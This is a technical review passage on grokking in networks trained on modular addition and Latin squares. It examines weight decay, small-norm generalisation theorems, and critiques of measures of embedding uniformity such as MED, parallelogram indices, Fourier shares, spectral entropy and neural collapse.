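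This qualifies the finding about λ, which came from networks that already had the rule. Nanda and colleagues trained from random weights at p = 53, where 30% of the table is only 843 pairs. Their networks never generalised with λ = 1 but did with λ = 5. They suggest that so few pairs can be memorised with a small weight penalty, and that stronger decay is needed to favour generalising over memorising. In the argument above, however, stronger decay can't change which solution has the smaller penalty, because λ multiplies both penalties. It does speed up the slow phase, so the larger value may have let the networks reach a solution that had the smaller penalty at λ = 1 too. These runs cannot distinguish the two explanations.

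### Three phases inside one network

If the efficiency account is right, a generalising circuit grows while a memorising one is still in place. Nanda and colleagues could check this because they knew which five frequencies their network used at the end of training. They computed two losses across the whole run. The restricted loss is the loss when the network's output keeps only the terms for those five frequencies, so it falls as the circle method improves. The excluded loss is the training loss when those terms are removed, so it rises as the network relies more on them and less on memorised answers.

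For the first 1,400 steps, the training loss and the excluded loss fell together, so the network was fitting its examples without the five frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall, and the weight norm declined. The training and test losses hardly moved, so they did not show that the network was replacing memorised answers with computed ones.

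The test loss dropped suddenly between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as the weight norm fell steeply. Nanda and colleagues call this phase "cleanup". Most of the generalising circuit had already formed, but what was left of the memorising circuit still added wrong scores on unseen pairs until decay removed it in this phase. The phase lasted 4.6 decay times, long enough for decay alone to shrink an unused weight a hundredfold. Four more networks with different random seeds went through the same phases. All had finished memorising by about step 1,400, but the later phases began and ended at different times.

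Varma and colleagues saw a similar order of events in one of their own runs. The weight norm peaked by step 200, the scores from the generalising circuit had overtaken those from the memorising one by step 1,500, and the test loss started to fall only at about step 3,500. They warn that their measure tends to overestimate the generalising circuit's contribution, so that circuit may have overtaken the memorising one somewhat later.

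These measurements show the order of events more clearly than the role of decay. The norms fall as excluded loss rises, as expected if decay drove the change, but a coincidence within one run doesn't test whether it did. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network without decay. It did not generalise and its excluded loss did not rise, so the circuit seems never to have formed. When they replaced decay with dropout, which switches off random units during training, the network generalised in all three runs at each of two dropout rates (20% and 50%). Some pressure against memorising seems necessary in this setup, and decay is one way to supply it.

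In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which studies two-layer networks, frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner depends on its initial size and on how well its phases line up. This leaves a Fourier representation (one built from sines and cosines) still mixed with other frequencies, and weight decay cleans it by pruning them. This is compatible with the account of Nanda and colleagues, who expected a memorised table to be spread over many frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), also on two-layer networks, gives decay a larger role, as a threshold that determines whether the Fourier structure forms at all. The run without decay fits this account better than one in which decay only removes leftover frequencies.

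### How much data a network with small weights needs

Mohamadi and colleagues prove a result about all solutions with small weights, whereas experiments compare the solutions that training finds. They contrast these small-weight solutions with the kernel regime, in which a network needs to train on a constant fraction of all pairs. They show that below a certain fraction, the expected squared error in that regime is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. This lower bound does not strictly rule out good accuracy, because a network can have a large squared error and still give the correct answer the highest score. They leave open whether a network in that regime can be accurate below that fraction.

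Their positive result applies to two-layer networks whose hidden units square their input. In the simpler version, the network receives a triple (a, b, c) and has to indicate whether c is the correct sum. There are p³ triples. The proof has two parts:

- Some network computes the whole table with small weights. Mohamadi and colleagues construct one from sines and cosines, with 8p hidden units and no weight larger than 1.
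- Networks with such small weights are limited in the functions they can represent. If one of them fits enough random examples, it is very unlikely to be badly wrong on the rest.

It follows that any network that fits the training set with weights close to the smallest possible will generalise, provided that the number of triples is well above p², a share of about 1/p up to logarithmic factors. For the usual task of choosing among p answers, the guarantee requires a larger share, about 1/p^(1/3). Instead of near-minimal weights, it requires the correct answers to lead by nearly the largest margin possible for weights of a given size.

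"Small" in these theorems refers to the largest single weight, which can fall while the weight norm rises. Replacing each hidden unit of such a network with eight copies and halving all the weights leaves the network's function unchanged, because the output involves three weights multiplied together and each copy therefore contributes an eighth of the original output. The largest weight halves, but the sum of squares doubles, because there are eight times as many weights, each with a quarter of its former square.

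Mohamadi and colleagues justify their choice by citing a proof that AdamW, run on the full training set, can converge only to points that satisfy the optimality conditions for minimising the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. On this view, AdamW ends at a network with bounded weights, which need not have the lowest norm among the networks that fit. Their own experiments used gradient descent with a small explicit penalty on the largest weight. The largest weight after generalisation stayed about the same as p increased, as the construction suggests.

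### Completing a Latin square

In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study the ordinary weight norm. A Latin square of order q is a q × q table with each of q symbols exactly once in every row and column, as in a finished sudoku. The addition table modulo q is one example. A network is trained on a random share of the cells and has to fill in the rest.

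Gu and colleagues define a minimum-norm solution as one with the smallest possible weight norm among all networks that score each visible answer at least 1 above every alternative. There can be many such solutions, and they may fill in the hidden cells differently. Gu and colleagues ask whether all, some or none of them generalise.

For addition, the probability that every minimum-norm solution reaches a given target accuracy on the hidden cells tends to 1 as q grows. This is true for any fixed share of visible cells, however small, and any target below 100%. The theorem holds for the table of any finite abelian group, meaning any addition-like operation in which the order of the two inputs does not matter. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and a separate embedding table for each input.

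The proof begins, like that of Mohamadi and colleagues, with an explicit network F* that uses the circle method. About log q frequencies are enough for the correct answer to lead by between 1 and 9 in every cell. A measure that increases with the minimum norm is about q for F*, up to logarithmic factors. It cannot be larger for a minimum-norm solution F, since F* also fits the visible cells.

Now suppose that F is wrong on a sizeable share of the hidden cells, and consider the combined network D = 9F − F*. In a visible cell, the correct answer leads by at least 9 in 9F and by at most 9 in F*, so D never puts a wrong answer ahead. In a cell where F is wrong, the correct answer has no lead in F but leads by at least 1 in F*, so D puts a wrong answer ahead by at least 1. D would therefore make many mistakes by a margin of at least 1, all in hidden cells. Its norm would also be low, because it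 combines two low-norm networks.

A counting argument rules this out, because low-norm networks of this kind can be wrong in comparatively few ways. Let N = q² be the number of cells. A short list of error patterns, with far fewer than e^(cN) entries for any constant c > 0, covers nearly all the mistakes these networks can make. For any one pattern on the list, the probability that a random choice of visible cells almost entirely avoids it is at most e^(−cN) for some c > 0. For large q, the visible cells will therefore almost certainly reveal every pattern on the list. The argument holds for networks with a norm of up to nearly q^1.25, well above that of the circle method.

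The theorem has a negative counterpart. If the Latin square is chosen uniformly at random, there is no rule to find, and no method, including one that favours small weights, can reliably fill in the hidden cells, because too many squares agree with the visible ones. With q = 97, 30% of the cells visible and a target of 90% accuracy, the bound puts the probability of success below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰.

Gu and colleagues also show that a function can be simple in the relevant sense without having a short formula. They shuffled the rows, columns and symbols of the addition table modulo 97. As a polynomial, the shuffled table has degree 190 and about 97% of its possible terms, like a table with no structure. But shuffling doesn't change the minimum norm, because a network can compensate by reordering its embeddings and outputs. All 30 networks trained on shuffled addition first memorised and then generalised,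 with a median accuracy of 100%. The 24 networks trained on random Latin squares fitted their visible cells but scored below 0.14% on the hidden ones, worse than the 1% expected from guessing. They may have predicted symbols already visible in the same row or column, which is always wrong in a Latin square.

How much the theorem explains about real training is less clear. It describes a limit as q grows, with no guarantee for any particular size. It also concerns exact minimum-norm solutions, and Gu and colleagues do not show that their trained networks are among them. Their runs at order 64, with 30% of the cells visible and six networks per table, give an idea of the gap:

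| Table of order 64 | Covered by the theorem | Median accuracy on hidden cells | Networks at 99% or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six binary digits, added without carrying | Yes | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| Addition modulo 64 | Yes | 94.9% | 3 of 6 |
| Pairs of numbers, each added modulo 8 | Yes | 94.1% | 2 of 6 |
| Symmetries of a 32-sided polygon | No | 87.0% | 1 of 6 |
| Addition modulo 8 combined with a random square | No | 23.1% | 1 of 6 |

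The theorem applies equally to the first three tables, but the networks learned only the first completely. They also learned much of the table for the symmetries of a polygon, which form a group where the order of combining elements does matter. Whether the theorem extends to such groups is an open question.

A network can also recover only the part of an answer that follows a rule. Gu and colleagues combined a binary sum with a random Latin square of order 32. The networks got the binary part right more than 98% of the time on hidden cells, while their accuracy on the full answer was no better than chance.

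### Other penalties and other kinds of simplicity

All these arguments support the idea that a low norm of some kind helps a network generalise on addition, but they do not show that the ordinary weight norm has to fall. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with two other penalties. One was the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours solutions with many zeros. The other was the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favours matrices built from few independent patterns. On addition modulo 97, with 40% of the pairs for training, both penalties produced delayed generalisation, and smaller coefficients made the delay longer. Under the ℓ1 penalty, the network generalised even though its ordinary weight norm rose after it had fitted the training set.

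This is a serious objection to using the weight norm as a general measure of progress, but a weaker one to the claim that low-norm solutions generalise, because they can still do so even if networks can also learn the rule in other ways. Notsawo and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of penalties, the length of the slow phase is proportional to 1/(ηλ), where λ is the penalty's coefficient. The solution reached after this phase generalises well only if the penalty suits the task.

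Musat's two-weight model of addition shows that the norm that favours the correct solution depends on the task. The fits all satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 2, and weight decay selects the correct one, (1, 1). An ℓ1 penalty would leave the model at its memorised solution, (0, 2), because the ℓ1 norm is 2 at every point between (0, 2) and (2, 0). The result reverses if the true weights are (1, 0) and the single training example is 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. The lowest ℓ2 norm is then at (0.8, 0.4), which is wrong, while the lowest ℓ1 norm is at (1, 0).

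Notsawo and colleagues show the second situation on a larger scale. The task was to recover 100 numbers, only five of them non-zero, from 30 linear measurements. With an ℓ1 penalty, the model fitted the measurements first and found the right numbers much later. With weight decay and large starting weights, the error on the unknown numbers also dropped abruptly, but it levelled off well above zero. The error dropped because decay removed what was left of the starting weights, as in linear regression. It stayed above zero because the measurements did not determine one component of the true solution. A late, sudden improvement is therefore not enough to show that a model has found the rule.

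Notsawo and colleagues' network generalised on addition with an ℓ1 penalty, but Nanda and colleagues had earlier tried one in their transformer and never saw generalisation. Nanda and colleagues suggested that ℓ1 concentrates the computation in few neurons, whereas the circle method needs to spread it out. Given the later result, this cannot be a general obstacle. The penalty may have been too strong, since Nanda and colleagues used coefficients of 1, 10 and 100, and the theorem of Notsawo and colleagues requires a small one. The two networks also differ in architecture, so the cause remains uncertain.

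The same weight decay penalty can favour different functions in different networks. Suppose a model represents a number a as a product uv, and decay acts on u and v. Since u² + v² is at least 2|uv|, with equality when |u| = |v|, the lowest penalty for a given a is proportional to |a|. Weight decay on the two factors therefore works as an ℓ1 penalty on their product. With matrices in place of numbers, it works as a nuclear-norm penalty, and Gu and colleagues use this to measure the penalty on an embedding followed by a hidden layer. Consistent with this, weight decay failed in Notsawo and colleagues' sparse task when the model stored the 100 numbers directly, but produced delayed generalisation when a deeper model stored them as products.

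## What it means for a representation to be uniform

Arguments about low norms concern the size of a network's weights. *Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the effect of weight decay through the arrangement of the embeddings. On their account, decay makes the embeddings uniform, and this uniformity lets the network generalise, as far as the training set allows. Other researchers use "uniform" and related terms for different arrangements, some nearly opposite.

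### Even spacing

Gu, Chen and colleagues call embeddings uniform when they lie evenly over a surface in the embedding space, and they extend the idea to a network's internal representations. Write φ(i) for the embedding of the number i, with φ(p) = φ(0). Their measure, the main embedding diff (MED), is the mean distance between the embeddings of successive numbers:

MED = (1/p) Σ ‖φ(i+1) − φ(i)‖, summed over i = 0, …, p − 1.

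MED is the length of a closed path that visits the embeddings in numerical order, divided by p. It reportedly falls as the embeddings become more uniform.

A mean distance cannot show whether the individual distances are equal. Suppose p = 4 and the embeddings lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first three steps have length 1 and the step back to the start has length 3, so MED is 1.5. Embeddings at 0, 0.1, 2.9 and 3 also give 1.5, although their spacing is very uneven.

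On a circle, even spacing can raise MED. Four evenly spaced points on a circle of radius R have a MED of 1.41R, but if they bunch together at 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees, MED drops to 0.26R. For points that go once around a circle in numerical order, even spacing gives the highest possible MED. A low MED therefore means that successive numbers lie close together, but they may be unevenly spaced.

### Parallelograms

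Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, measure a kind of order that depends directly on the operation. They mainly studied ordinary addition, without wrapping around, in a model that adds the two input embeddings and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. Four numbers with i + j = m + n form a parallelogram if

‖(φ(i) + φ(j)) − (φ(m) + φ(n))‖ ≤ δ,

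where δ is a small tolerance. The decoder then receives almost the same input for both sums. If the training set contains 6 + 8, and φ(5) + φ(9) equals φ(6) + φ(8), the model will also answer 5 + 9 correctly.

Liu and colleagues define the representation quality index (RQI) as the share of all possible parallelograms that the embeddings form. For the numbers 0 to 3, three parallelograms are possible, given by 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. Embeddings at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line form all three, so the index is 1. If the last embedding moves to 4, only the first parallelogram remains and the index is 1/3. In experiments with one-dimensional embeddings of the numbers 0 to 9, the accuracy they predicted from the parallelograms agreed well with the measured accuracy. They warn that the index is too strict for embeddings with many dimensions, because a decoder can use one orderly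 direction and ignore the rest.

The index does not work for modular addition, because the parallelograms modulo p can all hold exactly only if all the embeddings coincide. If every parallelogram held, φ(i+1) + φ(j) would equal φ(i) + φ(j+1) for all i and j, so every step from one number to the next would be the same vector. Since p such steps lead back to the start, that vector would have to be zero.

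When p is odd, p evenly spaced points on a circle form no parallelograms. Two different pairs of points on a circle can have the same midpoint only if both pairs are diametrically opposite, and an odd number of evenly spaced points contains no opposite pairs. The vector sums for equal answers still lie on the same line through the centre, so a decoder can recognise them. Liu and colleagues note that a decoder may treat all the points in one "pizza slice" of the plane alike, in which case the points could form parallelograms under the decoder's measure of distance, though not under ordinary distance.

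### Circles of a few frequencies

The circle method depends on a third kind of order. On a circle of radius R and frequency k,

φ(i) = R (cos(2πki/p), sin(2πki/p)).

A network that uses several frequencies has a pair of coordinates like this for each of them. To measure how closely a set of embeddings follows the pattern, let aₖ be the average of φ(i) cos(2πki/p) over all i, let bₖ be the same average with a sine, and let s² be the mean squared distance of the embeddings from their centre. The share of frequency k is

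Pₖ = 2(‖aₖ‖² + ‖bₖ‖²)/s².

For odd p, the shares of variation at frequencies 1 to (p − 1)/2 add up to 1. An embedding that forms a single circle has all its variation at one frequency. Random embeddings at p = 97 spread their variation over all 48 frequencies, with about 2% at each.

The number of frequencies varies between networks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that it grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus p in networks with trainable embeddings. They also proved a bound on how many random frequencies are enough to separate the correct answer from the others. At p = 97, four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the correct answer's score ahead of every other score by more than 10% of its own value.

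Networks can generalise with more concentrated or more distributed circuits. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks trained at p = 31 with Adam needed an average of 6.7 of the 15 frequencies to recover 95% of their test accuracy, while those trained with another learning rule needed 9.3.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which the embeddings and output weights of a two-layer network at p = 97 settled into a single plane. McCracken and colleagues found single-frequency solutions only rarely, at the edge of the range of training settings they searched. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that learned embeddings usually form circles, but sometimes form lines or looping, Lissajous-like curves.

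### Low spectral entropy

Spectral entropy measures how many directions a representation uses. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, apply it to the last internal layer before the output. They calculate the variance along each of the d principal directions of the representation and divide each by the total, which gives shares q₁, …, q_d. The normalised spectral entropy is

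H = −(Σ qₖ ln qₖ)/ln d.

H ranges from 0, when all the variance is in one direction, to 1, when the variance is equal in every direction. In a 128-dimensional space, a single circle splits its variance equally between two directions, so H = ln 2/ln 128, or 0.14. Five circles of equal radius split it equally among ten directions, so H = ln 10/ln 128, or 0.47.

Truong and colleagues call a representation with H = 1 "maximally uniform", and they associate generalisation with a fall in H. In all ten of their main runs, H fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, on average 1,020 steps earlier. A representation can therefore become less uniform in their sense while its points become evenly spaced around a circle, which others call uniform.

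Liu and colleagues had earlier used the unnormalised entropy to track the embeddings of a transformer trained on addition modulo 53. The entropy rose until the network generalised, then fell sharply as the embeddings formed a circle. But low entropy shows only that the points lie in few directions. Swapping the embeddings of two numbers would leave the entropy unchanged but would damage the order that addition relies on. Truong and colleagues also found that entropy collapsed in simple fully connected networks that never generalised.

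### Neural collapse

Neural collapse describes how a network arranges whole examples rather than input symbols. Researchers usually measure it in the last internal layer of a classifier, late in training. In modular addition, each class is an answer, so the class for 13 modulo 97 contains 97 pairs, including (60, 50). Let h(x) be the representation of example x, μ_c the mean for class c, μ the mean of the K class means, and M a fixed distance. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, state the conditions as follows:

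- Every example lies at its class centre: h(x) = μ_c.
- The centres are equally far from μ and as widely separated as possible: ‖μ_c − μ‖ = M, and (μ_c − μ) · (μ_j − μ) = −M²/(K − 1) for different classes c and j.
- The output weights for each class point from μ towards its centre.
- The network chooses the class whose centre is nearest.

With three classes, the centres form an equilateral triangle. With K classes, they form a simplex, a set of K points in K − 1 dimensions that are all the same distance apart.

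To measure the gathering of examples within classes, Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, use the ratio

NC1 = (variance within classes)/(variance between class centres).

Suppose two examples of class A lie at 9 and 11 on a line, and two of class B lie at −9 and −11. The variance within classes is 1 and the variance between the centres is 100, so NC1 is 0.01. Sakamoto and Sato mainly use a second version, which divides the variance within classes by the squared length of the longest representation. In this example it is 1/121, or about 0.008.

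The two versions differ when the classes merge. If both classes have examples at 9.9 and 10.1, their centres coincide. NC1 grows without limit as the centres approach each other, and its denominator is zero when they meet, but the second version drops to about 0.0001. Sakamoto and Sato intended this because they wanted to measure the tightness of the classes separately from the distance between their centres. In their experiments with handwritten digits, the classes tightened during the late rise in test accuracy.

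Han and colleagues point out that a network can meet the conditions on its training set and still assign new examples to the wrong centres. In their modular-arithmetic runs, examples began to cluster while the network was still memorising. They also trained an image classifier with a penalty on clustering, and it generalised just as well without neural collapse. That experiment used photographs, so it doesn't show whether a network could learn modular addition without any clustering.

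A set of embeddings forms a circle if it uses one frequency, and a simplex if it uses every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 with the same radius. In a simplex, any two embeddings are the same distance apart. This is the strictest form of even spacing, but it contains no information about the order of the numbers, since 5 is as far from 6 as it is from 80. Using fewer frequencies makes some numbers closer than others. Tan and colleagues therefore treat the circle as an alternative to neural collapse. At p = 97, the circle needs two dimensions and the simplex needs 96.

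### Three hard cases for MED

If all the embeddings coincide, MED is zero, its lowest possible value. The network then receives the same input for every pair and can only give the same answer each time, which is right for about 1% of pairs at p = 97. This arrangement also arises in the proof by Gu, Chen and colleagues that decay produces uniformity, where it gives the minimum norm in one lemma for a single value of the sum. A network that has fitted its training set cannot have collapsed completely, but MED alone still can't be used to identify a good representation, because a useless one gets the best score.

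Halving every embedding halves MED but doesn't change how the embeddings are arranged. If the next layer multiplies the embeddings by a weight matrix, doubling that matrix restores the network's predictions. This matters particularly for weight decay, which shrinks embeddings directly and so lowers MED even if their arrangement stays the same.

Absolute MED values are hard to compare between networks. When Gu, Chen and colleagues increased the embedding dimension from 512 to 1,024 at p = 43, the minimum MED fell from about 80 to about 60, but generalisation did not improve significantly.

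Circles of different frequencies raise another difficulty. On a circle of radius R and frequency k, the distance between successive numbers is

2R sin(πk/p).

At p = 97, the distance between consecutive numbers is 0.065R for k = 1 and almost 2R for k = 48, about thirty times as large. Both circles have the same 97 points, but neighbouring points on the k = 48 circle represent numbers that differ by 2, so each step from 0 to 1 to 2 crosses almost the full diameter. The two circles still work equally well for addition, because the correct answer leads the closest wrong answers by the same narrow margin on each. Those wrong answers are one above and one below the correct answer for k = 1, and two above and two below for k = 48.

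McCracken and colleagues remove this difference by finding the step d between neighbours on the circle and renumbering the inputs so that the frequency becomes 1. Tan and colleagues also reorder the labels before they plot their embeddings as a circle.

One identity covers the problems of scale and frequency together. For any embeddings with odd p,

(1/p) Σ ‖φ(i+1) − φ(i)‖² = 4s² Σ Pₖ sin²(πk/p).

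The left side is the mean squared distance. MED is at most the square root of this value, and equals it when all the steps are the same length. The right side combines the overall spread of the embeddings, s, with a weighted sum that is small only when low frequencies dominate. A fall in MED can therefore come from shrinking embeddings or from a shift towards low frequencies, and neither is necessary for addition.

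*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found that neurons in networks trained on a generalised form of modular addition spread almost evenly over the available frequencies, so there is no reason to expect low frequencies to be more common. If every frequency is equally likely, successive numbers on a learned circle are on average about as far apart as two random vectors of the same length.

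MED can be misleading, as the five-frequency network of Nanda and colleagues shows. If all five of its circles have radius R, successive embeddings lie 3.73R apart, whereas random vectors of the same length are typically about 3.16R apart. MED would therefore rank this network's embeddings below random ones, even though the network generalises.

Ordinary numerical order is even less suitable for multiplication, to which Gu, Chen and colleagues also apply MED. Repeatedly multiplying by 3 modulo 7, starting from 1, gives the non-zero numbers in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. A circle suited to multiplication has them in that order at the corners of a hexagon. Neighbouring corners are R apart, but the mean distance between consecutive numbers, from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on back to 1, is 1.58R.

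### What a sound measure would need

Independence of scale is the easiest requirement to meet, by dividing distances by the overall spread s. For independence of relabelling, a measure of order for addition should give the same result under every relabelling of the form i → ui + v, where u is fixed and non-zero and v is fixed, because these turn one valid circle into another. There are 9,312 of them at p = 97. The measure shouldn't give the same result under every reordering, because randomly shuffling the embeddings on a perfect circle would leave the points evenly spaced but stop the circle method from working.

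"Uniformity" has a different, established meaning in self-supervised learning, where networks learn from unlabelled data. *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) requires a uniformity measure to stay the same when the examples are reordered. This is reasonable when no operation connects the examples, but it would remove the information that matters for addition.

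A sound measure should also penalise collapse, but only when it makes inputs indistinguishable. Fang and colleagues want a measure to penalise representations that occupy few of the available dimensions too. On their proposed scale, 0 is perfectly uniform and complete collapse to one point of length 1 scores 1.41. A circle of radius 1 scores 0 in a two-dimensional space but 1.32 in a 128-dimensional one, so by their standard the circle that solves modular addition has almost completely collapsed.

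The measures respond to the three cases as follows, with sums taken modulo p:

| Measure | All vectors halved | Numbers relabelled, i → 2i | All vectors coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| MED | Halves | Changes | 0, its lowest value |
| Parallelogram index, fixed δ | Can rise | Unchanged | 1, its highest value |
| Combined share of the five strongest frequencies | Unchanged | Unchanged | Undefined |
| Spectral entropy | Unchanged | Unchanged | Undefined |
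| NC1 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Undefined |

An undefined value is better than a perfect score because it reveals the collapse. Of the measures that pass all three tests, only the frequency share also reflects how the embeddings of individual numbers relate to addition. The calculation takes negligible time for a table of 97 embeddings, although Gu, Chen and colleagues object that Fourier methods are often too complex to be practical. A more serious limitation is that the researcher must know the operation beforehand to choose the right waves. The share also cannot distinguish a circle from an ellipse, or from a line that the points traverse back and forth at a single frequency.

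Measuring the representation's shape separately from its relation to the operation avoids some of these problems. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) analyses the embeddings as an unlabelled cloud of points, which requires no choice of frequency or numerical order. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) combines a similar test for a persistent loop with two measures that use the labels: the correlation between position on the loop and the true modular values, and the error in treating addition of numbers as addition of angles. A circle with the numbers in the wrong order would pass the loop test but score poorly on both of these measures. As the network generalised, the loop became pronounced, the correlation approached 1 and the error fell to nearly zero.

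## Does weight decay make representations uniform, and is that enough?

Gu, Chen and colleagues argue that weight decay pulls the embeddings of successive numbers closer together, so that the model gives unseen pairs the same answers as nearby training pairs. The idea is plausible, but each step of their proof has a gap, and their experiments don't show whether weight decay changes the arrangement of the embeddings or only their size.

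### From correct answers to similar sums

The argument starts with a one-layer transformer that answers every pair in some block of the addition table correctly. According to Theorem 3.5 of Gu, Chen and colleagues, there are then vectors k₀, …, k_{p−1} and positive numbers δ₀, …, δ_{p−1} such that

‖φ(i) + φ(j) − k_r‖ < δ_r, where r = i + j modulo p.

Pairs with the same answer therefore have similar embedding sums. This is the parallelogram condition of Liu and colleagues, with one reference point for each answer.

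As stated, the theorem holds for any network, trained or untrained, because a finite set of vectors always fits inside a large enough ball. It is informative only if δ is small compared with the distances between the reference points, and the proof gives no such bound.

The case for a small δ rests on a simplified network. Apart from constant terms, the proof writes the output as

r′(l′(φ(i))) + r″(l″(φ(j))),

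where l′ and l″ are linear maps, and r′ and r″ set some coordinates to zero. It assumes that l′ and l″ have about the same operator norm (the largest factor by which a map stretches a vector), and concludes that φ(i) + φ(j) is nearly constant for each answer. Equal norms do not justify this. If l′ leaves every vector unchanged and l″ reverses its sign, both have norm 1, but the output depends on φ(i) − φ(j).

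A more serious problem is that no network of this form can learn the full addition table. Such a network gives answer c a score of the form u_c(i) + v_c(j) for inputs i and j. For a fixed i, the sum i + j takes every value modulo p exactly once as j varies, and the same holds for a fixed j as i varies. The scores of the correct answers, added over all p² pairs, therefore include every u_c(i) and every v_c(j) exactly once. The answers one above the correct ones have the same total, because i + j + 1 also takes every value once. On average, then, the correct answer scores no higher than the answer one above it, so it cannot score higher for every pair. With p = 2, this is the result that a linear model cannot compute "exclusive or". A network that adds modulo p must combine its inputs non-linearly, which the simplification prevents.

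The circle method, which places embeddings on a circle of radius R, illustrates the problem. The embedding sums of pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. At p = 97, they extend from 2R on one side of the centre to almost 2R on the other. The smallest ball containing them therefore has a radius of almost 2R and a centre very close to the circle's, whatever the answer. A non-linear network can add using these embeddings, but they satisfy Theorem 3.5 only with a δ too large to distinguish answers.

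### From a small penalty to close neighbours

According to Theorem 3.8, when the weight decay term W is below some level E, there is a positive δ such that MED, the mean distance between the embeddings of successive numbers, is less than δ. Such a δ also exists for any network, because a finite average is always below some positive number.

If W is the squared weight norm, the mean squared length of the embeddings is at most E/p, so MED is at most 2√(E/p). This bound holds for every arrangement of the embeddings, including a random one, so it shows only that short vectors are close together.

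The argument from Theorem 3.5 that puts the embeddings of neighbouring numbers close together does the same for every other pair. The parallelograms modulo p can all hold exactly only if all the embeddings are identical. Similarly, if the theorem's condition holds for the whole table with a single value of δ, any two embeddings are less than 2δ apart. A small δ would therefore put 5 close to 80 as well as to 6.

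Gu, Chen and colleagues try to show that decay favours this closeness by considering one answer at a time. In Lemma B.1, they take the pairs (i, j) that sum to 0 modulo p and seek embeddings x₀, …, x_{p−1}, none longer than M, and a linear map l such that l(xᵢ) + l(xⱼ) equals a fixed vector t for every pair. Since xᵢ + xⱼ has length at most 2M, the operator norm of l must be at least ‖t‖/(2M). In the proof, they reach this minimum by making all the embeddings identical, with length M. No other arrangement reaches it, because any difference between the embeddings requires l to stretch some vector further.

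But if the embeddings were identical, the network would always answer 0. It must keep them apart to get the other answers right, and the lemma doesn't cover the compromise between uniformity and accuracy. The lemma also concerns minimising the operator norm with a fixed limit on embedding length, whereas weight decay penalises the sum of squared entries and shrinks the embeddings too. For a 128 × 128 matrix, the square root of that sum can be up to about 11 times the operator norm, so reducing one need not reduce the other.

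The lemma is correct for a single answer, but the claim that MED must fall when the network has to get all p answers right is a heuristic.

### From close neighbours to unseen pairs

Suppose the training set contains (60, 51) but not (61, 50). Both pairs sum to 14 modulo 97. If every step between successive embeddings is shorter than δ, the two embedding sums are less than 2δ apart, and a network whose output varies smoothly will probably produce similar outputs for both. This is a reasonable explanation of how a nearby training pair could help.

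Theorem 3.10 is the reverse claim, that a correct answer on an unseen pair requires a nearby pair with the same answer, or a chain of pairs leading to one. The proof doesn't establish this. It uses the triangle inequality to get an upper bound on the distance between two embedding sums, but the answer can still be correct when that bound is large. MED is also an average, so some steps can be large even when it is low. The numbers 60 and 61 lie almost opposite each other on a circle of frequency 48, yet a network can still use that circle to add.

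### Embeddings during training

Gu, Chen and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the addition table at p = 47, 97, 211 and 379. In all four cases, MED and test loss fell together. MED is therefore a convenient indicator in these runs, but its fall does not show that the embeddings became more evenly arranged, since weight decay may simply have shrunk them.

The results for other operations make shrinkage a more likely explanation. MED also tracked test loss for multiplication, where numerical order is not the useful order. In that task, there is no obvious reason for the embeddings of 5 and 6 to move closer together, except that all the embeddings get smaller.

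When Gu, Chen and colleagues added more transformer layers, MED kept falling while test accuracy fluctuated widely. A low or falling MED therefore does not guarantee stable generalisation. They conjecture that deeper networks divide the embedding space into more, smaller regions, so unseen pairs keep crossing the boundaries between answers. A simpler possibility is that the later layers kept changing, which MED would not detect because it measures only the input embeddings.

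Embedding size also affected test accuracy. At p = 43, accuracy stayed around 70% with 128 dimensions but eventually reached 99% with 512. Gu, Chen and colleagues caution that these results depend heavily on the random choice of training pairs and may be hard to reproduce.

One experiment changed the arrangement directly by replacing the random starting embeddings with a Toeplitz matrix, in which each row repeats the previous one shifted by one place. At p = 97, with training fractions of 20, 25 and 30%, the networks began to generalise in about half as many epochs (passes through the training set).

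This start relates every number to the next by the same shift, which gives the network the numerical order it would otherwise have to learn from the training equations. But it does not lower MED, since a random vector is about as far from its shifted copy as from an unrelated random vector. The result suggests that an ordered start helps even when successive embeddings are far apart.

### An image task built from sums

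To test their idea beyond modular arithmetic, Gu, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on pictures that each combined four images from a dictionary of 11. The dictionary images were numbered 1 to 11, and the correct answer was the sum of the four numbers. The network trained on a quarter of the 11⁴ = 14,641 possible composites, using Adam with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001. It fitted the training set by about epoch 100. Test accuracy stayed between 30 and 40% for about 2,800 epochs, then rose rapidly to 100%.

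This is a clear case of delayed generalisation in a deeper network, but weak evidence for uniformity. Gu, Chen and colleagues do not report a measure of uniformity for this network or a comparison run without weight decay. The network had also partly generalised before the late rise, since its accuracy was already above the 6% it would get by always choosing the most common sum.

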